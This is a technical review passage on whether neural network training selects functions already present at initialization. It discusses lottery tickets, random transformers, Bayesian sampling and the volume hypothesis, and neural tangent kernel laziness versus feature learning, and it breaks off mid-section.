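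Wentworth also argued that no realistic network has enough neurons for one of them to match a typical complicated circuit by chance. The number of possible functions grows faster than exponentially with the size of the input, and so does the smaller number of possible circuits. A critic replied that the number of subnetworks also grows very fast, and that a network only logarithmically larger than a circuit can contain it. Both are right, because Wentworth was counting neurons in the intact network and the critic was counting the subnetworks that masks can select. The critic later accepted that "contains" was ambiguous, and had already doubted that being present at the start is the same as being easy for gradient descent to find.

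Wentworth's example of parallel connections with doubling weights is a simple version of the subset-sum construction. If two neurons are joined by 15 connections with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 16,384, a mask can produce any whole-number weight from 0 to 32,767, and the mask is that number written in binary. Pensia and colleagues' construction works the same way, but with random weights instead of powers of two. Wentworth's intuition that such a network contains nothing useful should therefore apply to their random network as well.

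The commenter who had cited the 65% result accepted Wentworth's more careful picture but thought he was overstating how wrong the simple one is, and Wentworth called this plausible. The commenter argued that slopes carry some signal about tangled subcircuits, and also noted that gradient descent needs random starting weights because identical neurons would all receive identical updates. Training therefore needs variety among neurons, but this doesn't mean that any of them are already part of a working circuit.

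Malach and colleagues proved that removing whole neurons from a network with one hidden layer, which leaves the remaining neurons computing exactly what they did before, is essentially as powerful as training only the output weights. Neither method can efficiently imitate even one rectifier neuron, because the number of random neurons or the size of the output weights may have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Removing individual connections can do it efficiently. The extra power of strong tickets therefore comes from deletions that change what neurons compute, which supports Wentworth.

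Christopherson and colleagues' comparisons offer some experimental support. SNIP, one of the methods they tested, chooses a mask by using slopes in the untrained full network to estimate how strongly each weight affects the loss. With 90% of the weights removed, its masks scored 9.5% on FashionMNIST, no better than guessing. Edge-popup does far better, partly because it calculates slopes inside the pruned network and keeps revising the mask. For example, in the network with three hidden neurons, neuron B outputs zero until its weight of −2 is removed. Edge-popup could start from a mask that omits that weight and get a useful slope from B, which SGD in the full network never would. But the SNIP result is only suggestive, because SNIP ranks weights by the size of their effect, whether good or bad, and was designed to find masks for later training.

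### Training only the edges of a random network

A stricter test keeps all the internal connections, freezes them, and trains only the readout, the final layer of weights that turns internal activity into answers. If the network already computes something useful, training the readout should be enough to recover it.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, ran this test on random two-layer transformers. They also ran a looser version in which they trained the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input symbol and its position. In the "needle" task, the model receives a series of labelled values and must return the value for a given label. Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock, here at 199.

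| Task | All weights trained | Embeddings and readout trained | Readout alone trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Needle | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Balancing parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The readout results mostly count against the idea that the random network already contains the finished function, but the embedding results are much more favourable to it. Zhong and Andreas argue that the random layers already perform the right computation on some small set of directions, and that training learns to encode the inputs so that they stay within it, which they call subspace selection. Unlike a mask, new embeddings change none of the connections inside the network, and ordinary gradient descent finds them.

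The embeddings may still account for much of the finished function. In modular addition, where sums wrap around, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in circles, which is a large part of the known solution. Success at balancing parentheses is harder to attribute to the embeddings. The task involves only four symbols, and the random transformer still scored 100% when the position embeddings were frozen too. That left 8,192 trained parameters, too few for memorization to explain the result.

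Random transformers have limits. With 16 dimensions instead of 1,024, a random transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained one of the same size scored 97.2%. On a task of memorizing arbitrary pairings, a random transformer learned 4.5% of them and a fully trained one 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable weights wrote mostly grammatical but incoherent text. Its loss was 2.64, about the same as that of a fully trained model with 0.7 million weights, while the best fully trained models reached 1.35. Zhong and Andreas also trained random transformers to imitate other small random networks, and the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. They leave open whether ordinary training develops the mechanisms they found or builds different ones.

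Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze a smaller part of the transformer, the weights that produce "queries" and "keys", and trained everything else. Attention compares queries with keys to determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. The model still developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what came after it. It scored 97.0% on a retrieval task, against 100% for ordinary training, and its loss on educational web text was 3.16, against 3.05. When Dong and colleagues instead fixed the attention pattern itself at random values, so that it no longer depended on the input, the retrieval score fell to 11.2%.

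Dong and colleagues conclude that the transformer architecture has a built-in tendency to form circuits such as induction heads. This is a weaker claim than saying the circuits exist before training. The induction heads appeared only during training, as the other weights learned to supply inputs that the random queries and keys could use.

### Which features exist at the start?

In image networks, simple features are often available before training. Zhong and Andreas cite earlier work in which a readout on a single layer of random image filters performed about as well as a fully trained network on some tasks. Wentworth thought such results were compatible with his view because the deeper layers still needed training.

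In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare trained and random language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

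But the random networks' features mostly responded to one token (a word or part of a word) or a handful of them, in late layers as much as in early ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The range of tokens is only a rough measure of abstraction, but it suggests that random language models preserve information about their input tokens and that the more abstract features come from training.

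Untrained language models also favour some tokens over others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token for 10.2% of the inputs. The same model with a different random initialization favoured a different token. The effect was barely detectable in a small LLaMA-style model. Traces of these biases survived extensive training, and Li and colleagues could use them to tell apart models that differed only in their initialization. So initialization can have a lasting effect on a trained model without contributing to its abilities.

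## Does gradient descent pick at random among the networks that fit the data?

The search for a strong ticket starts from one random network and looks for a mask that makes it work. The Bayesian sampling account considers all the random networks that an architecture could have started from. On this account, SGD reaches each function about as often as random draws of the weights would, counting only the draws that fit the training data. The claim is only about the probability of reaching each function, since nobody could train a useful network by guessing its weights.

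### Three probabilities

The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used this map to define three probabilities for a function f and a training set S:

- The prior, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f.
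- The Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S), is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes f, given that it fits every example in S.
- The optimizer's distribution, P_SGD(f|S), is the probability that a randomly initialized network computes f once SGD has trained it to fit every example in S.

The posterior follows from the prior:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not

P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit S. Because P(S) is the same for every f, conditioning on the data rules out the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. There is no such formula for P_SGD, so researchers have to estimate it by training many networks and counting how often each function results.

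A single neuron with two weights shows how the three can differ. It labels an input (x₁, x₂) positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and negative otherwise. Suppose every direction of (w₁, w₂) is equally likely at the start, and the only inputs we care about are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The training set contains only (1, 0), labeled positive.

| Labels for (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | Prior | Posterior | Gradient descent |
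|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +, +, − | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| +, −, − | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| −, −, − | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| −, −, + | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| −, +, + | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

Half of all random draws fit the training example, so each of the three functions that fit it has a posterior probability twice its prior. Gradient descent gives these functions different probabilities. If w₁ starts above zero, the neuron already fits and training stops at once. Otherwise, training raises w₁ in small steps until it is just above zero. Training never changes w₂, because x₂ is zero in the only training example. When training has raised w₁ to just above zero, the label of (1, 1) depends on the sign of w₂, so half of these runs end with three positive labels and half with the third row of the table.

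Gradient descent and random sampling agree here on the most likely function, but the probabilities they give the other functions differ by up to a factor of two. That difference would hardly matter in a large network, where Mingard and colleagues found that the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the same data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

They connect this unevenness to a result from algorithmic information theory, which limits how often random parameters can produce a complex function:

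P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

K(f) estimates the complexity of the function f, roughly the length of its shortest description, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. The bound implies that complex functions are rare, but not that simple ones are common, so researchers had to test for a bias toward simple functions by experiment. The bias is strong in networks of rectifiers, but deep networks with some other kinds of neuron lose it when their random weights are large enough.

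### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues estimated P_SGD by training between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from different initial weights in each experiment, usually stopping each one as soon as it made no training errors. They couldn't compare functions on every possible image, so they counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to a small test set. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to separate even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images, and the test set had 100 images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 images, and the network is large enough to fit the training data while producing any of these labelings.

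Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images is impractical, so the researchers estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. If a random network is infinitely wide, its outputs on any list of images follow a joint normal distribution, in which similar images tend to get similar outputs. The architecture determines the correlations. Given these correlations and the training labels, standard formulas yield the distribution of outputs on the test images. The researchers drew a million sets of outputs from that distribution and converted each set into labels for the test images.

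SGD and the Gaussian process had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each case, and the two estimates for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar, if sometimes looser, agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a text network on film reviews, and for four other optimizers.

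They suggest that the match arises because, if one function takes up vastly more of weight space than another, more starting points probably lead to it as well, and SGD's peculiarities would have to be enormous to reverse the order. If so, the match should fail when the differences in volume are small, and it did when they scrambled a fifth of the training labels. The shared functions still made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. The average error was 13.4% for the optimizer and 5.8% for the posterior.

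The optimizer's settings also matter on clean data. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call this a second-order effect. In their view, the prior explains why a network with far more weights than examples generalizes at all, and the optimizer explains some of the remaining differences between good networks.

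### What the approximation leaves out

These experiments used a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network, instead of drawing finite networks at random and checking whether they fit the data. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation therefore doesn't apply to practical networks. Conditioning an infinitely wide network on the data also leaves the statistics of its hidden layers unchanged, so this posterior excludes feature learning, although posteriors for finite networks can include it.

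The method also distinguishes functions only coarsely. Two networks that agree on 100 test digits count as the same function even if they disagree on every other input. Finer comparisons quickly become impossible, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks needed.

The 913 shared functions are also less impressive than they seem because errors on different test images are nearly independent, as Mingard and colleagues found. The probability of a whole labelling is therefore close to the product of the probabilities for each image, and agreement on hundreds of functions largely reflects agreement on how often each of 100 images gets the wrong label. Most of those images are easy for any good classifier, and the hard ones are probably hard for both methods. The result still shows that a random network conditioned on the data generalizes about as well as a trained one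 in this setting, and that the two make similar mistakes. It is much less informative about rare functions, which neither method sampled.

### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by carrying out the guessing procedure on finite networks, a method they called Guess and Check. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalize because solutions that generalize well fill most of the weight space that fits the data.

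They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, and repeatedly drew all its weights uniformly at random between −1 and 1 until it classified every training image correctly. The training set had 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Such tests have to stay small because random guessing would label 32 images correctly only about once in four billion tries.

Chiang and colleagues reported that the guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD, when they rescaled the weights of every network and then compared only networks with similar training loss. They noted that SGD would do much better without this grouping, since most guessed networks have relatively high loss.

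Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and traced much of the similarity to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialized SGD. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

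The scale of the weights affects only SGD. In these networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network predicts, so it makes no difference to a guessed network. In SGD, large initial weights produce large outputs, so once the network labels the training examples correctly, the loss is already tiny, the gradients nearly vanish and training more or less stops. With smaller weights, SGD continues to widen the margin, the distance between the training examples and the boundary that separates the classes. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the data, and it improved almost all of them. SGD finds the networks that generalize best even though, with so few examples, they must occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

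They then varied the networks' width and depth. Making the networks wider improved SGD but had little effect on Guess and Check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. Making them deeper hurt both methods or, on easy tasks, only Guess and Check, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. Their claim that depth is harmful covers only training sets of this size.

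### Two theorems on width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that random guessing can fail completely or succeed almost perfectly, depending on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorization, a simplified setting where the network is a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a simple function applied between them. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a limited number of measurements, which is possible because the true table has a simple pattern. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of the same row, so a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, ?) must have a 6 in the last place.

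Their first theorem is that as the matrices get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the measurements. With normally distributed weights, their chances of success differ by an amount at most proportional to 1/√width. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so in the example, knowing the 1, the 2 and the 3 would not help predict the missing entry. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the table in a two-layer version of the problem, so the optimizer is necessary in this case.

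The second theorem is about depth. Even before any data is used, a product of many random matrices is almost always close to a table whose rows are all multiples of one row. If the true table has the same pattern, nearly every guess that fits the measurements is close to it, and the chance of failure is at most proportional to 1/depth.

The first theorem seems to clash with Mingard and colleagues' results, which also concern very wide networks, probably because the inputs differ. In matrix factorization, each column of the table is the network's output for an input that has nothing in common with the others. Images of digits overlap heavily, so even an infinitely wide random network tends to give similar images similar outputs, and the training labels help predict the labels of the test images.

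The theorems don't automatically apply to ordinary networks. The first excludes the rectifier and fixes how closely a guess must fit the measurements, so guessing might still work under a stricter standard. The second requires a linear network and rescales the random weights. But together they rule out a general answer that holds regardless of architecture and data.

### Does more data close the gap?

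Methods from statistical physics can estimate the volume of good solutions without relying on random guesses to find them. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, calculated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space, at each combination of training and test accuracy. For a small network that learned to separate points on spirals, the solutions that made up most of the volume at zero training error had very high test accuracy, and it was even higher in deeper networks.

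Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended this approach to four tasks. Typical networks with low training loss generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one of the tasks it disappeared once the network was wide enough. The related paper *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* suggests one way SGD could do worse than random sampling. In grokking, a network starts to generalize only long after it fits the training data perfectly. The paper proposes that gradient methods settle too quickly, like a liquid that cools into glass, and get stuck in small regions of weight space where networks generalize badly.

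Peleg and Hein found SGD far ahead, while Yang and colleagues found it generally behind. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues many more. They tested dataset sizes in between, using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks.

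To estimate how many of these have a given training and test accuracy, they used a random walk called the Wang–Landau algorithm:

1. Flip a few weights at random and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change with a probability of g(old) / g(new), or always if that ratio is above 1. Here g is the current estimate of how many networks have that pair of accuracies.
3. Raise the estimate for the pair of accuracies where the walk now stands.
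4. Repeat, with smaller and smaller increases, until the walk visits every pair about equally often.

The walk is biased towards rare combinations. Once it visits all combinations equally often, the estimates used to balance it give the relative number of networks with each combination. The slowest run took 645 hours. The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data with the average accuracy after full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step.

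| Random sampling / gradient descent | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base model | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base model | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
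| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base model on MNIST, the gap falls from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate. Each additional example also narrows the range of test accuracies among the networks that fit.

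In every case the gap is smaller at 600 examples than at 30, but it doesn't always shrink steadily. In the deeper model on MNIST, it falls from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rises to 12.6. With small batches instead of the full training set, three of the six gaps grow slightly between 300 and 600 examples. Gradient descent's accuracy varied by several points from run to run in many of these cases, so some of the reversals may be noise.

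Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the reconciliation look stronger than it is. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, gradient descent's advantage grew, and the gap in points shrank because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6.

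Mingard and colleagues' result with 10,000 examples, where the posterior had slightly fewer errors than SGD, fits the idea that the gap eventually closes. But they used an infinite-width approximation with continuous weights, while Pakman and colleagues used finite networks with binary weights. No experiment has followed one kind of network from 30 examples to 10,000, and Pakman and colleagues say they were not trying to model large modern networks.

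### Two versions of the volume hypothesis

Pakman and colleagues count all the weight settings that fit the data and generalize well, wherever they lie in weight space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) focuses more on the size of individual regions and distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one.

The strong version is that training draws weights from a Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at any setting is proportional to its density at initialization multiplied by e^(−loss). Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent moves faster in directions where the loss curves more steeply. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½x² + 2y². After one unit of training time with very small steps, x has shrunk to 37% of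 its initial value and y to 2%. Across many runs, the final values are therefore about 20 times as spread out along x as along y. A posterior that started from a broad prior would be only twice as spread out along x. Adding the right kind of random noise to each step would correct this, but only after unrealistically long training.

The weaker version, which they find more realistic, applies only between basins. A basin is the region of weight space from which training leads to a particular low-loss region. Under this version, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the share of random initial weights that fall in its basin, though SGD can still distort the odds within a basin, as in the example.

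Put this way, the basin version is close to true by definition, at least for gradient descent without random batches. If a basin contains exactly the starting points that lead to a given outcome, its share of the starting points equals the probability of that outcome. The more interesting claim is that large basins also have large low-loss regions at the bottom, so we can predict what training will find from the volume of the solutions themselves. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would test this claim directly, but they leave it to future work.

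They did measure the volume around a trained network. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in random directions until the network's predictions changed by more than a small fixed amount, then used the distances to estimate how likely a random draw would be to land in that region. As they expected, the volume shrank during training. They also trained an image network to do well on its training data but badly on a separate set of images, and it ended up in a smaller region than a normally trained network. This supports a link between volume and generalization, but the evidence compares only two kinds of network.

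### One chance in 10 to the power 360 million

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing the trained model at random is about one in 10^360,000,000. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. This is consistent with the volume hypothesis, which is only about how likely the networks that fit the data are relative to one another. Almost all settings of the weights don't fit the data, and SGD is useful because it moves away from them quickly.

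The estimate also gives a rough idea of whether the trained model could have already existed as a subnetwork of the initial network. A network with 31 million weights has 2^31,000,000 masks, or about 10^9,300,000. If each mask gave an independent draw from the distribution of initial weights, the chance that at least one landed in the trained model's region would be about one in 10^351,000,000. A mask supplies only one bit per weight of the roughly 39 needed to specify the trained model.

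The comparison has several limits:

- The method tends to underestimate volume, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so 39 bits looks high, although part of the excess could come from weights that training moved far outside their usual initial range.
- The estimate covers one connected region around one trained model. Equally good models elsewhere in weight space don't count towards it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes a related point about volume in general: good solutions can take up a lot of space together even if each one is small, provided there are many of them.
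- The region includes only models whose predictions differ from the original's by less than 0.01 nats on average, a strict standard. Many more networks would reach a similar loss with different predictions.
- Masked networks are not independent draws. They share their weights and have many zeros, and a larger random network has more masks. Pensia and colleagues' construction, for example, finds a copy of a trained network inside a random one that has many weights for each weight it copies.

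So the figures make it very unlikely that a random network of the same size contained this particular trained model, to this precision, as a subnetwork. They don't rule out that some mask of the initial network would produce a good language model.

### Selection among functions

In the sampling account, the candidate functions come from all the networks that initialization could have produced. Any one initial network computes a single function, which almost never fits the data. So the function that training ends with doesn't have to exist already in the initial network, either as a subnetwork or as the function of the whole network. In the one-neuron example, half of the runs start with the wrong label for the training input, and in those runs gradient descent has to turn the neuron to a new direction. The odds of the final functions are still fairly close to those of random sampling.

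Mingard and colleagues compare this to the evolution of RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines the shape it folds into. Naturally evolved RNA takes on each shape about as often as random sequences would, even though it evolved through a long series of mutations.

The evidence is much better for the first of interstice's two claims, that the parameter-function map favours simple functions. The second, that SGD amounts to random selection among the functions that fit the data, holds approximately for wide networks with plenty of clean data, but fails for small training sets, noisy labels and some architectures. Even where it holds, P_SGD is an average over many initial networks, so it doesn't show how much a particular initialization determines which function the network learns. Arguments that predict a model's goals by treating training as a random draw depend on these average probabilities,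 and would work the same way if training had built every feature in the network from scratch.

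## How far do trained networks move from where they started?

The sampling account averages over every random network that an architecture could start from, but a real training run starts from only one. If training moved the weights only slightly, it could reach only the functions that small changes to the initial weights can produce. The initial weights would then determine this set of functions in advance, and training would select from it.

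### The functions within reach of the initial weights

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. Let θ0 be the initial weights and Δ the list of changes that training makes to them. If one weight changes a little, the output changes by about that amount times the slope of the output with respect to that weight. When many weights change a little, the effects add up:

f(x; θ0 + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·Δ

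Here ∇f(x; θ0) is the list of slopes of the output on x, one per weight. The dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its weight and adding up the products. The approximation ignores how the slopes change as the weights move, so its error grows roughly with the square of the movement. The right-hand side is linear in Δ but not in x, because the slopes can depend nonlinearly on x. The tangent space is the set of all functions the right-hand side can produce as Δ varies.

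For example, in the network with three hidden neurons, only neuron A, the one that rotated, was active on the three training inputs. Its input weights were (1, 0), so the network's output started as x₁. The output's slopes with respect to those weights are x₁ and x₂, so adding 1 to the second weight gives x₁ + x₂, the function that training found. No neuron or subnetwork computed this function at the start, but the tangent space contained a function that agrees with it on the training inputs. The two differ on other inputs, such as (1, −2). There, the trained neuron's sum is −1, so the rectifier outputs 0, but the linear approximation gives −1 because it keeps each neuron active for exactly the inputs that activated it at initialization.

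In the linear approximation, a single quantity determines how training proceeds. It is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(x′; θ0)

Suppose SGD takes a small step to correct an error on x′. It changes each weight in proportion to that weight's slope on x′, so the output on another input x changes too:

change in f(x) = −(step size) × (error on x′) × K(x, x′)

The kernel therefore measures how much correcting the output on one input changes the output on another. For neuron A's two input weights, K is 2 between (1, 1) and itself, 1 between (1, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 between (1, 1) and (1, −1). Correcting the output on (1, 1) moves the output on (1, 0) half as much and does not change the output on (1, −1).

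If K stays the same throughout training, the trained network computes its initial function plus a weighted sum of K(x, x₁), K(x, x₂) and so on, with one term for each training example. Statisticians call this a kernel method. The training labels affect only the size of each term.

### Why very wide networks barely move

Suppose a network has m neurons with no rectifier, each with one input weight and one output weight, and every weight starts at 1 or −1. Theorists usually divide the sum of the neurons' outputs by √m, because a sum of m random terms is typically about that size. If half of the neurons push the output up on the input 1 and half push it down, the output starts at 0. Raising it to 1 in a single gradient step requires moving each weight by 1/(2√m), which is 5% of the weight's size with 100 neurons but only 0.05% with a million. Each neuron in the larger network hardly changes,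 but the output still reaches 1 because all the changes push it in the same direction.

The same thing happens in deep networks. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) proves that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network stays close to the path of its linear approximation if the learning rate is below a threshold. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named this behaviour lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). Its opposite is called feature learning, or the rich regime.

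### Tickets in the tangent space

Wentworth based his 2021 revision of the lottery ticket hypothesis on this limit. In his version, the tickets are the functions in the tangent space at the random initial weights. Training searches for a weight change Δ that makes the linear approximation fit every training example. A network with far more weights than examples has many such solutions. Relying on work by Mingard and colleagues, Wentworth thought that SGD effectively picks one at random.

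If Wentworth is right, training is selection in a fairly strong sense. All the candidates exist before the network sees any data, and training adds none. SGD can also detect them in the intact network, because the tangent space consists of combinations of the same slopes that SGD follows. Wentworth thought the tangent space was the right standard for what a random network contains, rather than a single neuron or free pruning.

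The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* objected that this picture leaves out feature learning, which real networks do. In the wide limit, hidden neurons keep the functions they had at the start, so a neuron that detects cars after training would have needed to detect them before training too, like the dog neuron that Wentworth had called implausible. The limit also can't explain why a network trained on one task often learns a related task from few examples, because with a fixed kernel, training on the first task changes only the starting point for the second.

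Wentworth came to accept the proof that individual neurons don't change, but doubted that it ruled out feature learning. Interpretability researchers often find features in weighted combinations of neurons, and a change too small to see in any one neuron might show up in a combination. He suggested that principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, might pick up such changes, and he wanted to see measurements. The poster replied that a few special combinations change, but almost all don't.

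### What makes a network lazy?

Width is only one way to make a network lazy. Chizat and colleagues showed that, for squared error, training is lazy when the following quantity is much smaller than 1:

(distance from the right outputs) × (curvature) / (slope)²

The slope is how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and the curvature is how quickly that response changes as the weights move. If the slopes are large and the curvature is small, the network can reach the right outputs before its slopes have changed much.

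Multiplying the network's output by 100 multiplies the curvature by 100 and the squared slope by 10,000. If the initial output is zero, the distance stays the same, so the whole quantity falls by a factor of 100. This scaling can make almost any model lazy if its initial output is close to zero, whether or not it is a neural network. Larger initial weights have the same effect. In a network with one hidden layer of rectifiers, multiplying all the initial weights by 10 multiplies the output by 100.

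How the output scales with width also matters. If we divide the sum in the earlier example by m instead of √m, each weight has to move by half its size, whether there are 100 neurons or a million. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features if its scaling allows it.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this analysis to deep networks. They described each possible scaling by how the multiplier on each layer's weights, the spread of the initial values and the learning rate depend on the width. They proved that under any of these scalings, if training neither diverges nor stalls, then in the infinite-width limit either the last hidden layer changes during training or training follows a fixed kernel, but not both. Under the standard scaling, the learning rate has to shrink in inverse proportion to the width to keep training stable,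 and the limit is a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrization, in which a constant learning rate remains stable and every layer learns features.

They compared the two limits on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. After principal component analysis, the lists for American cities and states looked essentially random in the fixed-kernel limit. With feature learning, the cities separated from the states, more clearly in wider networks. This is close to the measurement Wentworth asked for, and the result counts against his view, at least in the limit.

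*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that features change in a rectifier network trained on text under supposedly lazy conditions, and argues that Yang and Hu's result doesn't apply to networks with rectifiers and a second hidden layer. Yang and Hu's proof does assume a smoother function than the rectifier. But a measurement at finite width can't refute a theorem about infinite width, and Yang and Hu point out that standard networks of ordinary width learn features.

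In practice, laziness is a matter of degree. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the two regimes, where a network's position depends on the overall size of its initial weights and their relative size across layers. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds learning rate and width as factors, and says that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit.

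### How accurate is a network confined to its tangent space?

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested finding the best function in the tangent space of a random network and checking whether it is about as good as the result of normal training. Chizat and colleagues had already run a very similar test.

The first experiment used artificial data. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons labelled 1,000 random inputs of 100 numbers each, and a "student" network with 50 hidden neurons learned from those labels. With small initial weights, the student did well on new inputs, and in a two-dimensional version its neurons turned towards the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With larger initial weights, the student still fitted the training data, but its neurons hardly moved. Its error on new inputs rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the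 linear approximation.

They then trained two image networks on CIFAR-10, each seven or eight times its usual width. They made a network lazy by multiplying its output by ten million, and checked that every rectifier was on for the same images after training as before.

| Network | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
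| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gap of about 30 points probably exaggerates the limits of the tangent space. The linearized networks failed to fit even their training images, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes gradient descent extremely slow in some directions. They also cite a linearized network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, and two methods with fixed, unlearned features that reached 82.3% and 84.2%. Good fixed features can therefore achieve most of a trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. But an ordinary network's initial weights provide poor features, and ordinary training does much better than choosing among them.

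### The menu changes in the first few epochs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when a network leaves its initial tangent space. They calculated the tangent kernel of a ResNet-20 at many points during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared the kernels with a distance that ignores overall size:

kernel distance = 1 − (overlap of the two kernels) / (product of their sizes)

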